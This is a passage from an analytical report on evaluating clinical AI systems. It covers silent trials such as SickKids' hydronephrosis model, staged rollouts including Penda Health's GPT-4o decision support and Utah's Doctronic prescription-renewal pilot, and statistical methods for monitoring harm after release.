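The silent trial that best shows what the method can catch ran at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto from August to December 2020. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports on a model the team had built for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. The condition clears up by itself in some children, and others need an operation. To find out which, doctors repeat the ultrasound every 3 to 6 months for years, and some children also have a test that involves a needle, a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The model used two ultrasound images of a kidney to estimate the probability of an obstruction, which the team defined as a blockage that surgeons ended up operating on.

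The team trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and tested it on a randomly chosen fifth of them. It reached an AUROC of 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. In the silent trial, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. On 523 kidneys from 150 children, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%, so the model had called every kidney obstructed, including the 387 that were not. The confidence interval around 0.50 had no width, which suggests that the model was giving nearly every image the same score.

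The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, 35 weeks old on average instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustment.

They first tested age and side by giving the model both as extra inputs, which raised the AUROC to 0.51. Then they blanked out one at a time, which gave 0.57 without age and 0.54 without side. In all these versions, the model still flagged at least 99% of the healthy kidneys.

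The remaining possibility was a difference in the images. The training images were JPEG files, which lose fine detail in compression, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep every pixel. Preparing the PNG files the same way as the old images did not help. When the team also saved each prepared image as a JPEG and reloaded it, the AUROC rose to 0.84 for the model that used images alone and 0.85 for the one that also used age and side. Kwong and colleagues do not explain what the model was picking up, but it may have come to depend on traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image.

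The file format caused most of the drop in performance, and the two causes a clinician would probably have suspected first had almost no effect. The original test could not have revealed this, because its images came from the same collection as the training images and had the same format. Nothing was wrong with the scans themselves, so no radiologist would have noticed a problem in them.

Converting the files fixed less than the AUROC suggests. Specificity was still only 26 to 32%, so at the chosen threshold the model would have flagged about 7 in 10 healthy kidneys. It was again ranking kidneys sensibly, but the threshold no longer suited its scores. The team then retrained the model on the old images and the silent-trial images together, and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys from 202 children. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them, sensitivity was at least 97%,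 and specificity was 52 to 54%. Part of the rise in AUROC from 0.84 came from the extra training data rather than the file conversion. The second trial was the right way to check the repair, because the researchers had already used the first set of patients to work out what to fix.

The team counted repeated scans of one child as separate cases, which makes the results seem more certain than they are. They also checked the final model separately by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal area. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group with any obstructed kidneys, but the 100% for girls is based on only six such kidneys. Surgery is an imperfect measure of obstruction, because surgeons and families differ in how readily they choose it. The trial counted a false alarm when the model correctly spotted a blockage that the surgeon decided not to operate on.

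A silent trial can also include the people the system will affect. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 patients and families, of whom 68% supported using AI in their care. Those who objected worried that it would replace conversations with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

### What the published trials measure

Most published silent trials report little beyond accuracy figures. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent trial. The great majority reported measures such as AUROC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians at the site had established as correct, and those that did varied in how thoroughly they checked. The papers gave less attention to whether clinicians could work with the system or whether anyone had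 consulted patients. A team can calculate an AUROC without checking anything on site, for instance by treating billing codes as the right answer, but that AUROC measures only agreement with the codes.

The terms and the reasons for running a trial varied from paper to paper, and no formal guidelines exist. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful". The 75 papers probably also make the tested models look better than they are, because a team whose model fails in a silent trial has little reason to publish. On the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's page *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked on the SickKids study, calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard".

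McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which grew out of the work at SickKids and aims to write the missing guidance. According to AIML's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), it had a steering group of 30 people and planned to survey current practice, gather expert opinion and produce how-to material for hospitals, clinicians and patients. The group prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants the silent stage to cover costs, law, ethics and the way people work as well as accuracy. In February 2026 it was still developing the guidance, and McCradden said she would eventually like silent trials to be mandatory.

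This would be a sensible rule for most hospital software, given what the SickKids trial caught, but its support comes from a fairly small group. Four of the hydronephrosis researchers, including McCradden, also co-wrote the paper that introduced CANAIRI, and McCradden co-wrote the scoping review. If the rule required only "a silent trial", without specifying the ground truth and the limits, a hospital could comply by running the software for a month and reporting an AUROC.

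### What nobody can see while the output is hidden

Hiding the output makes accuracy much easier to measure. Suppose that sepsis software flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis under usual care. In a silent trial, 60 of the flags are correct. Once nurses can see the flags, they treat some patients early and prevent, say, 25 of the cases. The records then show only 35 correct flags out of 100, so the software looks much less accurate because it helped prevent sepsis. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* identifies this as a general difficulty with judging systems in live use. A silent trial avoids it, though not completely, because doctors who notice a patient's decline themselves may also prevent the predicted outcome.

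A silent trial can count the alerts a ward would have received, but it cannot show how staff would react to them. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* includes alert frequency among the things to measure at this stage, along with missing data and delays. If the count is 40 a night, the hospital can raise the threshold before any nurse has to deal with the alerts. But if the count is 6, the hospital cannot learn from the trial whether nurses will still open the sixth alert after a month of false ones, because alert fatigue develops only in people who receive alerts.

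A silent trial also cannot show over-reliance. In the prostate trial described earlier, a pathologist held off ordering an extra stain to wait for the software's answer. During a silent trial, the same pathologist would have ordered the stain, and the hospital would have recorded the usual, safer practice. A silent trial measures the software's errors and the clinicians' errors separately, so it cannot show how many errors clinicians would make when using the software. They may catch most of its mistakes or start to copy them.

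A silent trial also can't show whether patients benefit. EAGLE's 44 minutes would help a patient only if an oncologist acted on the result sooner, and no oncologist saw it during the silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* leaves clinicians' over-reliance on the system, their overruling of its recommendations, and unplanned effects on their work to later studies in which they see the output. Researchers can test some of this earlier by showing clinicians old cases in a simulation, but the clinicians will know that no patient depends on their answers.

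### When the system seems to have spotted a danger

During a silent trial, the software might mark a scan as showing a collapsed lung when the radiologist's report does not mention one. A researcher who sees both may feel obliged to call the ward.

The argument for staying silent is that nobody yet knows whether the software is right. If SickKids had reported every flagged kidney, it would have told families that their child might need an operation in 387 cases where the kidney was healthy. Patients in a silent trial get the same care they would get without the software. On this view, the hospital owes them its usual standard of care, which doesn't include unproven alerts.

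This argument weakens as the evidence builds up. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine a related practice, in which a hospital withholds a working model's scores from some patients so that developers can retrain it on data it has not influenced. They argue that a doctor who has a sufficiently accurate score is obliged to consider it, and that where patients could come to harm without it, withholding it may be wrong even if they have volunteered. At the start of a silent trial, the model has not yet been shown to be that accurate. A successful trial may show that it is, and a hospital that then keeps the scores hidden for another six months because of administrative delay is withholding something of value.

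*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that withholding a system's output is less troubling when the condition is not life-threatening and existing practice usually finds it, as with tooth decay. The EAGLE trial came close to meeting the second condition, because every patient had the rapid test and the sequencing anyway. Withholding is more troubling when a radiologist has missed a collapsed lung, because a patient who could have been treated that day may die by the next.

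A hospital can reduce the conflict by deciding beforehand who may look at the output and when. If the computer seals the predictions until the outcomes are known, no researcher sees a warning while there is still time to act on it. This spares researchers the dilemma but doesn't help a patient whose doctors have missed something. For dangerous conditions that can be treated quickly, a better arrangement is for a second doctor, outside the care team, to review the scans where the software disagreed with the radiologist's finished report. That doctor judges the image rather than the alert, and phones the ward if the image shows a problem. Each call slightly compromises the trial by changing the care of a patient it was only supposed to observe, so the team should count and report the calls.

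The hospital's research ethics board should see this plan before the trial starts. In the United States, silent studies usually qualify for a faster review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the board still has to decide whether the software counts as a medical device and examine how it performs for different patient groups. At SickKids, the board approved the study and did not require written consent from parents. Going without written consent is easier to defend when the hospital has also decided what it will do if the hidden output suggests a child is in danger.

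## Limited live use: first patients, randomised rollout and rules for widening it

A system that has passed its silent trial has not yet affected anyone's care. In limited live use, a few clinicians start to see the output and may act on it, while everyone else works as before. The hospital gets its first evidence of whether clinicians copy the software, ignore it or use it well, while few patients could be hurt.

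### What a hospital can widen

A hospital can widen live use by adding users, sites or sicker patients, or by giving the AI more freedom to act, and each brings its own risk. New users are often less keen than the volunteers who went first, and they add to the load on the computers. New sites have different equipment and different patients. In sicker patients, the same error does more harm. Giving the AI more freedom to act leaves fewer people who could catch an error before it reaches the patient.

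Freedom to act is the hardest of these to measure. On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that would grade it, though the office may still change the draft. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft sorts clinical AI by what a system does before a clinician decides. An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed clinician chooses to. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

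A hospital can trace a problem more easily if it widens one thing at a time. Suppose it adds ten wards in the same week that it lets the software order blood tests by itself, and unnecessary tests then double. The new wards may be using the software badly, or the software may order too many tests everywhere, and the hospital can't tell which. The criteria for each gate need a minimum number of cases as well as a pass mark. If one alert in 50 led to harm, a ward would still get through its first 20 alerts without harm about two times in three.

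### Pilots, randomised clinicians and stepped wedges

The simplest design is a pilot, in which a few willing clinicians use the system for some weeks and report what goes wrong. Pilots are cheap and good at finding practical faults, but poor at measuring benefit. The volunteers are usually enthusiasts, and their results can only be compared with their own from the month before, when flu, for example, may have been more common.

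The hospital can make the comparison fair by choosing at random who gets the system. Randomising individual patients rarely works for decision support, because a clinician who learns something from the software with one patient will remember it with the next. Researchers therefore often randomise clinicians, so that each one has the software either throughout the trial or not at all. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so researchers learn less from 100 patients seen by one clinician than from 100 patients seen by 100 clinicians. Clinicians in the same building also talk to each other, so those without the software may learn from those who have it. Randomising whole clinics avoids this, but may leave only a dozen or so to compare.

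In a stepped-wedge rollout, every clinic gets the system eventually, and chance decides the order. An invented example with three groups of clinics looks like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Off | On | On | On |
| Group B | Off | Off | On | On |
| Group C | Off | Off | Off | On |

In month 2, researchers can compare group A with groups B and C, and with its own results from month 1. The design appeals to hospitals that already planned to introduce the system gradually, because they only have to randomise the order. But most of the months with the software on come late, so the analysis has to separate the software's effect from anything else that changed over the four months. By month 4 there is no comparison group left. If the hospital has to wait at a gate after month 2, the delay weakens the planned analysis, so a good design has to allow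 for it.

### Should the system stay the same during the trial?

All of these designs are easiest to interpret if the software doesn't change. Jacqueline You and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for hospitals that borrows the four phases of drug testing. It evaluates safety, then whether the system works under favourable conditions, then whether it improves on existing care in ordinary conditions, and finally how it performs after general release. In drug testing, evidence from one phase carries over to the next because the drug is the same molecule throughout.

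Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) object that large language models don't behave like drugs, since the models and their instructions keep changing and users learn how to get better answers. Under their proposed "dynamic deployment", the system may keep changing during the trial, with continuous measurement of whether each change helps. They would borrow from adaptive trials, in which researchers alter the treatment or the allocation of patients as results arrive, following rules written beforehand.

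Freezing the software during a trial forces staff to leave known faults in place, but changing it every week may mean that no single version is used with enough patients to prove anything. A hospital can partly avoid both problems by allowing changes in an opening period, then keeping the system fixed while it measures the results. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya did roughly this.

### Penda Health: from a button to a background check

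Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees over 1,000 patients a day. Most see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and must treat everything from fevers to high blood pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes for mistakes.

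Version 1 went live in February 2024. Clinicians requested written feedback by clicking a button and choosing a topic. Early on, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, comparing the notes before the feedback, the feedback itself and the final notes. The team scored each piece of feedback from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), except in one case that had too few notes to judge. Of the other 99, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found nothing unsafe.

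Clinicians used version 1 in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda rebuilt the tool as a check that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or leave. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

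Testing with clinicians before release caught several faults. The team first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. In one build, closing a red alert triggered another check of the half-finished notes, which produced another red alert, and so on. The first design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

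### Problems that appeared only in use

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the redesigned tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, checking their notes and logging alerts that they did not see. The first month was an induction period, in which clinicians got used to the tool and the team kept adjusting it.

Team members who sat in with clinicians during that month found that the tool was slow. Response times had risen sharply with the number of clinicians using it at once, which no test with a handful of users could have shown, and some warnings came too late to be useful. The engineers rewrote the code and got the average response under three seconds. The alert thresholds also needed more work, because the model prompted clinicians for details they don't routinely collect and for tests the clinics couldn't do.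 Some clinicians usually wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Changing the software couldn't fix this, so Penda had to persuade them to write notes during the consultation.

Penda noticed the most serious problem only because it also ran the tool in shadow mode, which let it compare clinicians who saw the alerts with a group whose alerts were hidden. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check was still red. A high rate could mean that clinicians weren't seeing the alerts, weren't reading them or had decided against them. At the start, the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were leaving about as many red alerts unresolved as those who couldn't see any.

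From March, Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, discussed real cases at training sessions and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes to begin with. The share of their visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts.

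An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the induction period after seeing a clinician who had the tool. The software had produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician check the child's breathing and give oxygen, and an audit of the model's output would have scored those alerts highly. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts weren't yet appearing reliably and Penda wasn't recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

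A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician was in the comparison group, also died. The software had flagged the danger several times, but it was running in shadow mode, so nobody saw the alerts. Silent trials raise the question of what a hospital owes a patient when hidden output points to a danger, and so does every trial that logs alerts for a comparison group without showing them.

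### The rollout study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over a reported 39,849 visits, though the groups in their breakdown add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March to mid-April, after the induction period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%). During the induction period, when the tool was being repaired and the coaching hadn't started, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. A hospital that had judged the tool on the first month would probably have dropped it.

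The ratings imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of ordinary visits and 49% of visits with the tool, though not all of these errors were dangerous. Agreement between two doctors judging whether the same visit contained an error was low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping rather than better care. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis.

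Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, and about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the tool's group and 4.3% in the other said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including reports of the two deaths, and the reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused the harm.

### The 2025 trial: no clear change for patients

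A smaller but more independent trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the same redesigned tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. A safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping the trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it, but two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

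The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Family doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. But after adjustment for the clinician and the clinic, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant.

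The raw count favours the group without the tool and the adjusted figure favours the group with it, probably because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw a clinician without the tool, while at Zimmerman 1,088 of 1,489 saw one who had it. If failures are more common at Zimmerman, for instance because its patients are sicker, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of the 16.

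The trial also gave the first solid estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, the doctors rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate, so 42 were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the doctors thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 284. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified choices concerned advice that the doctors had rated safe, so clinicians at Penda ignored good advice much more often than they wrongly followed bad advice.

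One result was unfavourable to the tool. Clinicians who had it classed 50% of the patients they assessed as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool recognised some patients as already diabetic, so they were not classed as at risk. But the number of diagnosed patients was almost the same in both groups, 32 and 33, which gives that explanation little support unless the count leaves out people with an older diagnosis. With so many comparisons in one trial, the difference could also be due to chance. It deserves a follow-up, because the harm from a missed risk of diabetes develops over years and would not appear within 14 days.

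Even in a careful trial, the comparison group can get the tool by mistake. A configuration error temporarily gave some comparison clinicians access, and there were 45 recorded violations before staff fixed the error.

### Why the two studies answer different questions

The rollout study measured whether clinicians made fewer mistakes, judging by their notes, and the trial measured whether patients fared better within two weeks. The trial also found that clinicians did better with the tool. When the doctors rated the notes from 2,000 of its visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. However, at most a few more patients avoided a treatment failure.

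One reason is that most patients recover anyway. Six in ten had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up even if the clinician prescribes the wrong treatment. Whether patients seek help elsewhere is also a poor guide to the quality of their care. In the rollout study, those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

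The trial may also understate the tool's effect. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool until a few days earlier, and clinicians seem to retain what they learn from it. Penda's standards were already high, so there was less to improve. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably do better. But with a failure rate of 2.0%, even a very good tool would have little room to improve outcomes within a fortnight.

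Someone therefore has to write down the criterion for widening before the results come in. Penda's tool passed if the criterion was fewer errors, but not if it was fewer treatment failures. On this evidence, giving the tool to all of Penda's clinicians looks reasonable to me only as a cheap way to improve documented care, since it cost about 4 US cents per patient and the trial's reviewers found no serious harm that it had caused. Claiming that it makes patients healthier would need much more evidence.

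### What 99 clean cases can show

The 2024 audit found nothing unsafe in 99 cases, which sounds reassuring. Let *p* be the true share of unsafe outputs. The chance that 99 randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 99 times. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{99} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{99} \approx 3\%$$

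By the rule of three, after *n* cases with no bad event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Penda now sees 1,000 patients a day. With a tool that clinicians use in 60% of visits, a 3% rate of unsafe advice would affect about 18 visits a day.

In the later trial, doctors put 1.1% of the outputs they judged in their worst category. If the same share of outputs had been unsafe in the audit, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been 0.989⁹⁹, or about 33%. The team would have had to read 271 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The comparison is rough, because the trial's doctors judged only red alerts, from a redesigned tool, and didn't work for Penda. But the same calculation applies to any small audit. The 99 clean cases were enough to justify a cautious next step, but far too few to show that the tool was safe.

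### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and a more modest benefit takes far more patients. For the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the number of patients in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

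where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the top line is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) and the bottom line is 0.005², which gives about 10,800. The trial's planners then multiplied their figure by 1.5, known as the design effect, because patients of the same clinician resemble each other.

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
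|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

Running the same trial for longer wouldn't have solved this, because the design effect grows with the number of patients per clinician, and a clinician's thousandth patient adds almost no information. The planners assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. On those assumptions, 100 clinicians could provide no more information than about 17,800 independent patients, however many they saw, and detecting a fall to 1.5% requires 21,600. With 90 patients each, the trial would have needed about 360 clinicians, more than three times as many as Penda could offer.

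Rare harms are even harder to detect. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and the researchers' advisers calculated that detecting a modest change in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial. A hospital that waits for a trial to rule out rare harm will never widen use, so it has to widen on partial evidence and keep counting harms.

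### Utah: a program that renews prescriptions

A closely watched attempt to widen a system's freedom to act is under way in Utah, where software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state suspended some of its licensing rules for the company under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026.

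A patient proves their identity online and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and then either renews for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The agreement sets out three phases:

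| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5 to 10% each month |

The order of the phases is sensible, but the conditions for moving between them are weak. The agreement names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next phase starts (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). By the rule of three, a true rate of serious errors of up to 1.2% would still be possible after 250 patients without one, and up to 0.3% after 1,000. The list of permitted medicines has 192 entries, from vitamin E to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so 250 patients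 would average little more than one per medicine. Many medicines could reach phase 2 before a doctor had reviewed a single renewal for them.

Accounts of the phases also differ. The founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would be stricter than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much looser.

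Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The doctors thought the software was overcautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. Before the launch, Doctronic had advertised a 99.2% match with clinicians, but that figure came from a different task, treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations.

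The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information that the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer would probably not know about it either, and the two would agree. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which would give the reviewer a second source. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the state's medical board, describes tighter requirements on records, an outside check of the company's data and the removal of one medicine from the list.

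The same slides call the software's overcaution "good", but one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the agreement rates from phase 1 will come from a stricter system than the one patients are using, and the reasonable course would be to restart the count of 250.

The dispute over the pilot was mostly about who had been consulted. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend it, complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went out and the state could cancel the pilot at any time. About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence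 Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found weaknesses, and there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

The pilot was still in phase 1 on 9 October, seven months after its launch, when *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described it. The 12-month agreement was due to end later that month unless the state granted the one extension it allows. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October. August AI's software will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic's does, Expect Fitness's will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health's will prescribe acne treatment, including to people who don't yet have a prescription. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*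 (Stevens, 2026) reports that clinicians will review the early cases and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. But the state approved a second renewal service, and one that can start new treatment, before the first renewal service had publicly passed a gate.

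## Monitoring after release and the statistics of noticing harm

Trials like Penda's are too small to reveal rare harms, so a hospital will learn about them only after it puts a system into general use. To detect them, staff have to keep measuring the system's performance and comparing it with limits they set beforehand.

### Four things to watch

A hospital can monitor an AI system's inputs, its outputs, what clinicians do with those outputs, and what happens to patients. Signals closer to patient outcomes reveal more about harm, but they arrive later and need more labelled cases, meaning cases where someone has established the right answer.

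| Signal | Example | What it can catch | Typical delay | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of blood results missing | Broken data feeds, new equipment, different patients | Hours to days | None |
| Outputs | Share of scans flagged | Scores that shift after an upgrade | Days | None |
| Use | Share of alerts dismissed | Alert fatigue, use on the wrong patients | Days to weeks | A sample, to judge whether staff were right |
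| Outcomes | Missed cancers, deaths | Harm itself | Weeks to years | All the cases counted |

Input checks are easy to run, but they flag many harmless changes, such as when a ward starts to admit older patients for whom the software works equally well. They also miss some harmful changes, such as when similar images come to indicate a different disease.

Checking a model's outputs can reveal unexpected problems. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software on its X-ray equipment. The AI had not changed, but the share of women it flagged for recall tripled to nearly half. Staff could see this without knowing which women had cancer, and they fixed it by setting a new threshold for the upgraded equipment. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models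 in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hospital's sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the pandemic and staff temporarily switched the model off.

A steady flag rate is weak evidence that software is still performing as well as before, because it can miss more sick people while flagging more healthy ones. Running the old and new versions on the same scans can reveal such changes. The radiologists' guidance describes a department that did this after an update to its software for measuring lung nodules. The two versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

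*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* reports that most current monitoring consists of automated tests on data and error rates, and warns that this gives too little weight to the people who work with the system. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care changed. In San Diego, a sepsis model sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and staff acknowledged nearly all of them. Deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, but other changes may have contributed because the study compared outcomes before and after the model was introduced.

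Staff can also rely on software for patients it was never meant for. In an illustrative case from the radiologists' guidance, a child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours for a report. The software that moves urgent scans up the list is only for adults, but the radiographer, who has noticed the bleed, assumes the software will flag the scan. An audit of the software's accuracy in adults would not reveal this problem.

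### Adding up the evidence case by case

Harm happens at some rate even when a system works well, so staff need a way to tell a real increase from a run of bad luck. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which quality engineers have used since the 1950s. It keeps one running total *S* and updates it after every case:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + w)$$

Suppose 2% of patients normally come to a defined harm, such as a diagnosis delayed by more than a week, and the hospital wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. Each case adds a weight *w* to a running total. The weight is the logarithm of how many times more likely the case's outcome is at a 4% rate than at 2%. A harmful case adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.69, and a harmless one adds ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.02. The total never falls below zero, so a long period with few harms can't mask a later increase.

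In the running total, about 34 harmless cases cancel one harmful case. At the normal harm rate of 2%, there are 49 harmless cases for every harmful one, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 4% there are only 24, so the total tends to rise. If the hospital sets the alarm threshold at 3, five harmful cases among 25 patients are enough to trigger the alarm.

At the doubled rate, the running total rises by 0.0079 per case on average. At that pace it would take 380 cases to reach the alarm threshold of 3, but the total cannot fall below zero, which shortens the average wait to about 290 cases. By then about 12 patients have been harmed, roughly 6 more than at the normal rate. If doctors recognise the harm only a month later, the alarm comes a month later and more patients are exposed in the meantime.

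The alarm also goes off when nothing has changed, on average once every 3,400 cases. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but slows detection:

| Alarm limit | Average cases before detecting a doubling | Average cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 410 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 540 | 29,000 |

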